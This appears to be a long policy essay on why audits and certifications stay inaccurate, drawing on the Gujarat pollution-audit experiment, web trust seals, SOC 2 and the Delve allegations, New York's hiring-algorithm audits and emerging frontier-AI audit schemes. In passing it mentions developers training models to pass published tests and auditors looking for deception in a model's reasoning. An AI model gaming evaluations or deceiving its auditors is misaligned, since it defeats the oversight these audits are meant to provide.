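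The particle readings show how the auditors had been cheating. Under the old rules, nearly three-quarters of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean. The real readings were scattered widely, and 59% were over the limit. Plants switching on their filters just for the audit would not explain the clustering. Some may have done this, since they knew the dates, and even honest readings would then have been misleading. But those readings would not have fallen so reliably just under the limit, and plants under the new rules knew the dates too.

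### The same auditors with different reports

The new rules did not merely attract better auditors. The same firms, with the same training and instruments, told the truth much more often when they no longer profited from lying. Of the 34 audit firms working in 2010, 15 audited plants in both groups at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules.

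The pollution audit experiment is the strongest causal evidence so far about why inaccurate tests persist, because chance decided which plants came under the new rules. Comparisons between credit ratings from different years or agencies always leave room for some other cause. The method of measuring pollution did not change during the experiment, and the auditors already knew how to take an accurate reading, so immature science cannot have been the obstacle to accuracy.

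The budget also changed, whereas an ideal test of the reassurance hypothesis would have held it constant. The flat fee was nearly twice the average price under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than faking it, while the fee rose by only 21,000, so the increase did not cover the extra cost of honest work. They also argue that without any checks, auditors would have kept the extra money or shared it with the plants, and gone on inventing numbers. That is convincing, but it shows only that higher pay was insufficient. Auditors still needed more than 15,000 rupees to take honest readings.

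Still, a shortage of money does not explain 13 years of fictional audits. The old price reflected what customers wanted, since a plant that only wanted a certificate had no reason to pay for laboratory work. The cost of reform was also small compared with its benefits. The researchers tentatively estimate that it cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits worth about $7,300.

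It is less clear who was at fault. The experiment shows that the reports were being corrupted because plants chose and paid their own auditors and there was a lack of checks. This fits the rival explanation, self-interest, in which the party with something to hide controls the test. The reassurance hypothesis is about the people who ask for the result, which in Gujarat was the board. The board's behavior only partly fits that hypothesis. For more than a decade it accepted reports it did not believe, although it could have decertified the auditors. But it also collaborated on an experiment that was likely to expose the whole system, which an agency that only wanted paperwork would have avoided.

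### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules emitted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

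The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The improvement came from the worst polluters, who cut their emissions but still didn't comply. This fits the way the board punished plants. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found one at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Accurate reports therefore gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to cut emissions. If the board had never punished anyone, the auditors might have become just as truthful, but the rivers would have stayed as polluted as before.

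### Where the reform might not work

The researchers tested the four parts of the reform as a single package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. Some parts would probably fail alone, since a plant could still pick a friendly auditor under a fixed fee, or pay a randomly assigned auditor on the side. Paying auditors for accuracy may have had an effect of its own, because the pollution levels they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. But that comparison relies on timing instead of random assignment, so something else that changed that year could explain the rise.

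The study lasted only two years. With more time, plants might have found ways to bribe the engineers who did the backchecks. Under either set of rules, around 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the researchers suspect that the dirtiest plants were especially likely to skip the audit under the old rules. Better incentives for auditors don't help when a plant isn't audited or a product isn't submitted for testing.

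The most important limit is that pollution can be measured again. An engineer can return to the same pipe ten days later with the same equipment and check the auditor's reading in time to adjust the auditor's pay. A credit rating can't be checked this way. If a security with a stated risk of 7.8% defaults, that doesn't show the rating was wrong, and it would take the outcomes of several hundred unrelated securities to show that the true risk was 10%. Mortgage securities are related, since they tend to fail in the same year. A regulator who wanted to pay rating agencies for accuracy would have to wait a long time to learn which ones were accurate.

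The other parts of the reform don't depend on repeat measurement. An official body could assign rating agencies to issuers at random and pay the agencies from a common fund, and governments could do the same with the auditors of AI companies. That would end shopping for favorable ratings and remove the customer's influence over the agency. But without a second measurement to compare with the agency's own, nobody could tell whether the agency was being accurate or doing as little work as possible.

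## Website seals and AI certificates: what business customers and the public ask for

Companies display privacy seals on their websites to show that visitors can trust them. For years, these seals had no check like the one in Gujarat, where engineers could catch a dishonest auditor by repeating the measurements. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked them using data from a company that tests websites automatically. Sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

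### How sites with seals behaved

Edelman's data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software used websites as a careless visitor might. It typed a different email address into each form and counted the messages each address received. It installed sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman applied the results to about half a million of the most popular sites and compared TRUSTe with BBBOnLine's rival privacy seal.

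| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

An untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the TRUSTe seal, so visitors should have been more suspicious of sites that displayed it. Sites with forms or downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, and they might also be more likely to buy a seal. When Edelman looked only at those sites, TRUSTe's members still did significantly worse than the rest. BBBOnLine's members did better than average, with three bad sites instead of the expected seven, but that difference could be due to chance.

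Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and that it sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe also said that two of four bad members Edelman had named were no longer in the program and that a third had been on its list by mistake.

TRUSTe had a point that the two systems measured different things, since a site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But visitors seem to have taken the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and SiteAdvisor tested for things they would object to. If SiteAdvisor's tests were too strict, more sites without the seal would have failed too, so strictness doesn't easily explain the gap between sites with the seal and sites without it.

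### Why a lenient seal attracts bad sites

A seal does little for a site that visitors already trust but may help a dubious one a lot. If both can get the seal equally easily, the dubious sites have more reason to apply, a problem economists call adverse selection. TRUSTe relied mainly on self-assessments, whereas BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

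TRUSTe also had little reason to remove members, who paid up to $7,999 a year. Rejected applicants paid no membership fee. From January 2003, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints about its members and concluded that none required a member to change its practices. It had revoked two seals in ten years. Its terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

If visitors had known this, they would have ignored the seal and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some visitors never learn, and that others learn slowly because they judge a seal by the sites that had it in the past. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies that preferred a private seal to the regulation the Federal Trade Commission was threatening. The commission endorsed such programs in 1999. Those early members gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit.

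TRUSTe's membership lists fit this account. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These lists include less popular sites, which probably explains why the 2006 figure is below 5.4%. Edelman had no measurements from the early years, so he assumed that sites behaved then as they did later.

The sites that bought the seal fit the reassurance hypothesis better than the visitors who trusted it by mistake. Those visitors, like the investors who believed inflated credit ratings, might still have cared about accuracy. The sites could measure the seal's value by showing it to a random half of their visitors and comparing sales, a calculation that does not depend on whether the seal is accurate. Hundreds of sites renewed the seal every year. Edelman cites a study of comparison-shopping sites that found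 merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

BBBOnLine's privacy seal, which cost up to $7,000 a year, attracted far fewer sites. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and it then closed to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. Buyers seem to have passed over a better test at a similar price, which is one of the patterns that would most strongly support the hypothesis. However, BBBOnLine was slow and had a backlog, so some sites may not have wanted to wait, and it is not certain that its seal was more accurate.

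### When neither side can judge quality

The operator of a site that installs spyware knows that it does, even if visitors don't. In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Grigg (2008) argues that security products are different because the seller often can't judge them either.

Grigg starts from economic models of markets in which one side knows more than the other. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a "lemon," but the buyer does not. In insurance, the customer may know more about the risk than the company does. Grigg puts security in a category where both sides are ignorant, and he calls the products sold there silver bullets.

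His example is a burglar alarm, whose owner can check that it beeps but not that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it would reveal little about the next burglar, who may be more skilled and will look for gaps the test missed. Schneier thought people would soon learn from crime rates if an alarm was useless. Grigg is more pessimistic because attackers adapt their methods to the defenses they meet.

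In principle, a buyer could calculate what a security product is worth. If a breach costs C and has probability p, and the product reduces the cost by a fraction S and the probability by a fraction s, its expected benefit is

C × p × (S + s − S × s).

Suppose a breach would cost $1 million and has a 5% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $50,000. A product that cuts the cost by 20% and the probability by half is worth $30,000. If it cuts only the cost, it is worth $10,000. Neither the buyer nor the seller can tell which is true.

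Buyers then decide on other grounds. A breach brings bad publicity as well as direct losses, and competitors will point out anything the victim failed to buy. Say that lacking a product everyone else uses would add $2 million in lost business after a breach. At a 5% chance, that adds $100,000 to the company's expected loss, twice what even a perfect product could save in direct losses. It is rational to buy the product even if it does nothing. (These figures are invented, but the reasoning is Grigg's.)

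Every company therefore ends up buying the same set of products, which the industry calls best practices. A company that switches to something better takes a risk, because it will stand out if anything goes wrong. Grigg expects such a set to change rarely, but quickly once it does. He quotes the security engineer Ross Anderson, who wrote that managers often knowingly buy poor products from big-name suppliers because this makes them less likely to lose their jobs.

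Grigg admits that his evidence about what buyers and sellers know is anecdotal. His account combines immature science with demand for reassurance. Buyers settle on a common test because nobody can identify the good one, and then they stay with it because they fear blame. If he is right, a better way of evaluating AI models would replace the old one only if enough customers switched together or someone made the old one's failures public. Grigg's example of making failures public is a California law that forced companies to tell people when their data had leaked. Breaches that companies would once have hidden became news, and one of the first, at the data broker ChoicePoint in 2005, sharply lowered the company's share price.

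### Certificates for AI suppliers

A business that wants to buy an AI product often asks the supplier for a SOC 2 report. Sherry explains in *The Delve Scandal*, a report for Inc., that accounting firms issue the report after reviewing a company's security practices and controls, and that compliance with such standards can decide who wins a contract. In June 2026, the compliance company Scytale sent billboards and an LED truck through New York's Tech Week with the message that a potential customer had just asked for SOC 2 and the supplier didn't have it. Constantin (2026) writes in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals* that AI startups are losing business because they lack a report. Scytale profits from worry about lost deals, but its slogan suggests that its customers' own buyers ask for SOC 2 reports.

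A SOC 2 audit covers matters such as who can access a customer database, but it does not test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice or whether an agent can be tricked into deleting files. The supplier pays for the audit, as banks paid for credit ratings.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is specific to AI, but its certificate covers a company's management process. Auditors, whom the company hires and pays, check whether it has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses them regularly and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate can be useful, since a company without such a process is unlikely to notice many problems. But the standard sets no maximum rate of harmful answers, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if one's model gives such answers ten times as often as the other's.

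AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced in 2025, adds tests of the agent itself to a review of the supplier's controls. The supplier pays for this certificate too, but the company behind the standard also works in insurance. If insurers pay when certified agents fail, researchers could eventually use their claims records to measure how well the certificate predicts failure. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 offer no similar way to check whether certified companies have fewer incidents than others. No study appears to have made that comparison for any of the three.

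Insurers should be the customers who care most about accuracy, because they lose money when a test misses a problem. But they can protect themselves without improving the test, by capping what they pay, raising the price for everyone or refusing to cover AI. Some have begun to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. An insurer that covers a thousand companies needs to know roughly how many will make a claim, which is easier than knowing which ones will. When the people harmed can't sue successfully, or the harm exceeds the policy's limit, the insurer has no more reason than its client to want an accurate forecast.

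### The allegations against Delve

The startup Delve promised to use AI to get companies through SOC 2 and similar audits in days. Investors valued it at $300 million in July 2025. On March 18, 2026, a writer using the name DeepDelver, who said their employer was a client, accused Delve of faking compliance.

*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company Delve gave customers ready-made evidence of board meetings and tests that had never taken place. It also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and that the audit firms approved them without real checks. SOC 2 rules require auditors to be independent and form their own judgment. According to the post, a new client could publish a web page listing impressive security measures before doing any of the work.

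Delve denies this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It says that it never issues reports, that independent, licensed auditors test each customer's controls, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It describes its templates as starting points that customers must edit, and says that reports have similar wording because everyone works from the same standards. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" and that the startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Sherry notes speculation that the posts' author had ties to a competitor. According to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of an April press report, Delve's chief executive conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve dropped substandard audit firms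 from its network and offered customers free new audits. None of this establishes fraud, though the concession suggests that at least some of the audits were poor.

DeepDelver also writes that their own employer had no time to rewrite Delve's standard policies, so it adopted them although it knew it would "technically be lying" to clients, auditors and investors who read them. The company "just wanted to get the job done quickly and move on." Delve first asked for $15,000. When the company threatened to go elsewhere, Delve lowered the price to $6,000 and included a second certification and a penetration test. By this account, the company compared prices and famous client names and set aside its doubts about whether the process could pass a real audit. DeepDelver is anonymous and has reasons to exaggerate Delve's faults, but less reason to invent this fault in their own employer.

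When the allegations became public, several customers left quickly. Sherry reports that the AI sales company 11x said it would change providers. Wispr Flow, which makes dictation software, hired a rival of Delve and announced an internal audit that had found gaps "between policy and implementation." Bland, which builds AI agents for phone calls, hired an independent auditor to check that its controls worked. (Lovable, Delve's best-known customer, had already moved to another provider in late 2025.)

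Security agencies kept the polygraph after a much more authoritative critique, but they had no better lie detector to switch to, whereas Delve's customers had several competitors to choose from. Their departure shows that they wouldn't accept just any certificate, but they may have left only because their own customers had stopped believing Delve's, not because they wanted accuracy. Wispr Flow and Bland provide better evidence of a wish for accuracy, since both examined their actual security as well as arranging for new paperwork.

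Critics soon connected Delve to security incidents. PointGuard AI's *Delve Compliance Failure Enables Malware Supply Chain Exposure* says that attackers planted password-stealing malware in LiteLLM, a widely used AI project that had obtained its certification through Delve. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through AI tool* reports that in April the hosting company Vercel traced a breach to Context.ai, an AI tool one of its employees used. Reed (2026), in *The Vercel Breach Wasn't About Vercel*, adds that Context.ai had also used Delve.

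These cases are weak evidence about the certificates. Delve had more than 1,000 customers, and a few of any 1,000 software companies will have a breach in a given year, even if their audits are honest. Researchers would need to do what Edelman did and compare the rate of incidents among Delve's customers with the rate among similar companies that used other certifiers or none.

### Cover against blame and cheap screening

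A certificate that predicts harm poorly may still be useful to business customers, for example as protection against blame, which is a form of reassurance. A purchasing manager who required SOC 2 can say, after a breach, that the company did what everyone does. But this protection may be weaker than managers think. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates prove flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. A manager who understood this would have a reason to ask how good the audit was.

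The other use of seals and certificates is to exclude the worst suppliers cheaply, which is a real alternative to the reassurance hypothesis as an explanation for demand. Grigg draws here on the economist Michael Spence's model of the job market. In that model, employers can sensibly prefer applicants with degrees even if the courses taught them nothing useful, as long as degrees are harder for less capable people to get.

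In a hypothetical market of 100 suppliers, 10 are reckless. If 90% of the careful suppliers can get a certificate but only half of the reckless ones can, a customer who requires one will choose from 81 careful suppliers and five reckless ones. The reckless share falls from 10% to about 6%. That is a useful reduction from adding one line to a contract, and the customer can then test the few products it is seriously considering. If the certificate instead attracted reckless suppliers to the extent that TRUSTe attracted bad websites, their share would rise to about 20%.

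A weak certificate can help customers screen suppliers, but only if bad suppliers find it harder to get than good ones do. DeepDelver says Delve told its clients that none of them had ever failed an audit. A certificate that no client fails to get would exclude only companies that couldn't pay $6,000. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant Oliver says he thinks the problem extends beyond Delve and that SOC 2 has become a checkbox exercise.

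Customers who use certificates to screen suppliers would ask how many applicants fail, and would stop accepting a certificate that everyone gets. Customers who want protection from blame would mainly ask whether other companies accept the certificate. A survey of purchasing departments could show which questions they ask, how many people read past the first page of a SOC 2 report, and whether they would pay more for a supplier with a stricter report. The reaction to Delve doesn't show which motive customers have, because the companies that publicly left it were suppliers who needed a certificate to show to others.

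### What the public would accept

Members of the public rarely see a SOC 2 report, but they may see a label on a product or hear that experts have tested it. Merchants with seals could charge higher prices, which suggests that many shoppers respond to a label without ever examining its basis.

Labels can also reduce trust. Consumers who think a web seal is unreliable, or who doubt its issuer, tend to suspect the site of trying to manipulate them. A bad enough test can therefore stop reassuring people, but this depends on its reputation, and TRUSTe's history shows that a reputation can stay good for years after the test's quality has declined.

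Opinion polls about AI testing do little to show whether people want information or comfort, because people who want either would say that companies should test AI before releasing it. An experiment could separate the two motives by showing people the same AI product with the same safety label, and telling one group that the test behind it catches 95% of dangerous products and another that it catches half. If both groups trusted the product equally, the label would be reassuring people regardless of the test's accuracy. If trust fell sharply in the second group, the public might want better tests, provided that someone told them which tests were better. No published study of AI labels appears to have varied the stated accuracy of the test. Such an experiment would cost far less than Active Site's laboratory trial.

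## AI audits required by governments

A government can require audits across a whole industry, as New York City has done with software that screens job applicants. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, in July 2023 the city became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Illinois and the White House have since turned to audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Those audits have no results yet, so most of the evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from New York's law.

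### What the New York audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job candidates, if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgment. The employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using it.

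The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects within each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the share of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look more closely. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

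The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants. These are four of its 14 combined groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

In the example, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, and it would have been about 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. The rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women make up 0.7%. This exception is statistically sound, since a ratio based on 17 people means little, but it can prevent an audit from revealing how a tool treats the smallest groups. In the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, employers had left out 20% of the ratios under this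 exception, mostly those of indigenous groups.

Some tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores most of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is then 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if men have the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits, so they had little commercial reason to criticize the method.

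The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses good employees. Software that picked applicants at random would be useless for hiring but would have ratios close to 1. The law also doesn't require auditors to test for bias by age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether to audit the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. Auditors decide for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

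### 18 audits from 391 employers

In the fall of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and it does not cover a tool that counts for slightly less than the interview. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance."

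The audits that did appear were favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios (2.3%) below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate that rule. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

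The law gave employers a reason to hide bad results, although these findings do not prove that they did. The fine for using a tool without a posted audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and the city relied on complaints to find violations. The researchers knew of none. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more. As with ratings shopping before the financial crisis, the public can see mainly flattering results even if every auditor is honest.

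Posted audits did little for job seekers. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages, and none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. If the law reassured anyone, it was probably the officials who could point to it and the employers with good audit results. The law did affect at least one company, which said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

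### A regulator that rarely found a problem

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' publicly posted audits and identified one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real, the department found about 6% of the problems. The city's 311 hotline also misrouted 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools, so complaints were not a reliable backup.

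Immature science and cost are poor explanations for why the department missed problems when it reviewed 32 public documents. It did not use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. The department seems to have been satisfied once the documents existed. Another possibility is that it simply neglected the reviews, as a consumer agency with many other laws to enforce.

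Later events fit the reassurance hypothesis less well, because one public body checked another and published an embarrassing result, and the department agreed to most of the resulting recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a new division for data analysis, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. WilmerHale sells advice on avoiding such enforcement, so it has some interest in making it sound imminent.

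### Illinois and the White House Accord

The Illinois law is the first in the United States to require annual outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit requirement starts only on January 1, 2028. It applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first penalty would be less than 0.2% of the developer's revenue from the previous year.

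Illinois requires an audit of compliance, not a test of whether a model is dangerous. Under the bill summarized in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, developers must write and publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A framework might promise a test that catches only half of all dangerous models, and if the developer runs that test, an auditor can truthfully report that it complied. The audit would still catch a developer that skipped its tests or never installed the safeguards it had announced. But like the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it would mostly provide evidence about how a company is managed.

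The federal government is moving faster, through an agreement with companies instead of a law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls, the procedures they use to manage their own risks, are due by January 31, 2027.

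The companies are therefore choosing their auditors a month before they know the minimum those auditors should find. That makes it hard to judge whether a candidate is qualified. One set of standards might suit a firm good at checking paperwork, while another might require people who can break into a data center or find deception in a model's reasoning. Without a standard, an auditor also has to agree with the client on what to examine, which gives the client influence over the audit.

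The order has a practical defense. Contracts, security checks and access to a company's systems take time, and a month is short. An auditor hired in December could spend January on these and start the audit itself in February. The companies could also expand the contract once the standards appear.

A greater concern is that standards for a company's controls may specify what its safety team must do without specifying how many serious problems a competent auditor should catch. Officials can easily confirm that six companies have each hired an auditor by a certain date, but it is much harder to confirm that the auditors are good. Announcing the hire would give a company much of the reassurance it might want, but a company that wanted accuracy would also be willing to replace an auditor whose skills turned out not to meet the standards.

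### The unpublished federal framework

The executive order that set up voluntary government testing in June 2026 also called for a framework under which developers could submit a model up to 30 days before releasing it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported on August 4 that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and that only participating companies would know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology.

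A commentary from the Cato Institute argues that secrecy defeats the purpose of an evaluation, which is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If something goes wrong, a business that uses the model should be able to tell whether it made a mistake or the model had a flaw nobody could have foreseen. It can't do that if it doesn't know what the government tested, or even which companies the framework covers.

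Officials have reasons to keep some details of their tests secret. A developer could train a model to pass a published test, and a detailed description of a cyberattack scenario might help attackers. Forlini could not establish whether national security was the actual reason for the secrecy. In any case, officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish which risks they test for, who does the testing and how often the tests miss a deliberately planted fault.

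Secrecy fits poorly with the idea that the government mainly wants to reassure the public, because a test that nobody can read offers little comfort. Calling the tests "voluntary" also understates the government's power. Forlini reports that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. Officials willing to do that were not just looking for passing results. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials had good evidence for stopping those models or for allowing others.

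### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that frontier developers let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Krywko reports that these evaluators would have about as much access as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable.

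Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mostly need access to people. In his view, giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none.

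Chiodo nevertheless thinks Amodei's plan is "extremely naive," because auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks on Friday will start to see its employees as friends and find it harder to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." She also expects commercial and political interests to shape redactions, regardless of the rules.

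Capture of this kind can happen without a bribe, and an auditor's accounts would not reveal it. Rotating auditors would help, although when one leaves after a few months, the replacement needs time to learn what the first one knew. Rotation was not enough in Gujarat because clients still paid the auditors and nobody checked the results.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make results useful once companies have let evaluators in. Access alone does not make a test predictive. OpenAI had complete access to its own models and usage logs, yet its difficult-prompt tests predicted the direction of changes in misbehavior about as well as chance. An outsider who ran the same tests with the same access would have done no better. Access allows evaluators to build a good test or check an old one against real use, but does not ensure that they do either.

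### How independent the evaluators are

On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organizations that test AI systems, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have the kind of access senior employees have, protection from retaliation, and freedom to publish after a time-limited redaction process. Under these conditions, developers would not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment would depend on the findings.

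Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the forum's own members are independent. Many depend on charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and people move frequently between evaluators, funders and AI companies. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the standards organization Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed a charity's AI grants.

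Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who has left an AI company, given his shares to his sister and taken money from his father's charity. During the evaluation, the company offers him a job at four times his salary. He also knows that the company may never invite him back if his report is unfavorable. A rule about payment for findings can't easily remove that worry, since a company can decline to renew an evaluator's access without giving a reason.

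New York's law has a similar gap. It bars auditors from working for the employer or the software vendor "at any point during the bias audit," but an auditor who had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool could leave the vendor the week before the audit or join it the week after.

These posts are polemical, and a connection is not evidence that a result is false. Most people who can test frontier models learned how in or near the companies that build them, so a rule excluding everyone with a past connection would leave few competent auditors. Some evaluators with such connections have also published unwelcome findings. Apollo Research, for example, admitted that its early-warning tests predicted poorly. But readers can't see the reports that evaluators softened or the problems they chose not to pursue, so a few such findings are limited evidence about the rest of their work.

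The companies' influence extends beyond individual auditors. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that the businesses that make and sell AI also have a major role in designing and promoting its evaluations. These businesses use the results both to market their products and to argue for or against regulation.

### Four questions about a design

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Of the competing proposals it describes, some would embed evaluators in the companies, while others would rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that certify a model against specific claims or requirements. Another, from *Frontier AI Auditing*, would grade audits by level of assurance, from a short review of one system to continuous checking designed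 to withstand deception. The most useful differences between the proposals are in who selects the auditor, who pays, who publishes the findings, and who checks whether the auditor has been right before.

Under both the New York and Illinois laws, the audited company hires its own auditor. The open letter on embedded evaluators also leaves it to each company to invite evaluators, but it asks companies to embed several organizations and let them report where they disagree, which would make it harder to shop for a lenient evaluator. If developers can choose among several certifiers, the certifiers have the same incentive to be lenient that credit rating agencies had. A government could remove that incentive by assigning certifiers at random. Requiring a high level of assurance doesn't stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, because they could pick a friendly auditor even for a thorough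 audit.

The letter calls for funding that continues even when findings are unflattering, but does not specify its source. Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded evaluators comes from resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In the United States, those inspectors work for the nuclear regulator, so a plant's owner can't end their jobs by declining to renew a contract. If developers paid a levy into a common fund, like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors after the reform, AI auditors would have similar protection without being government employees.

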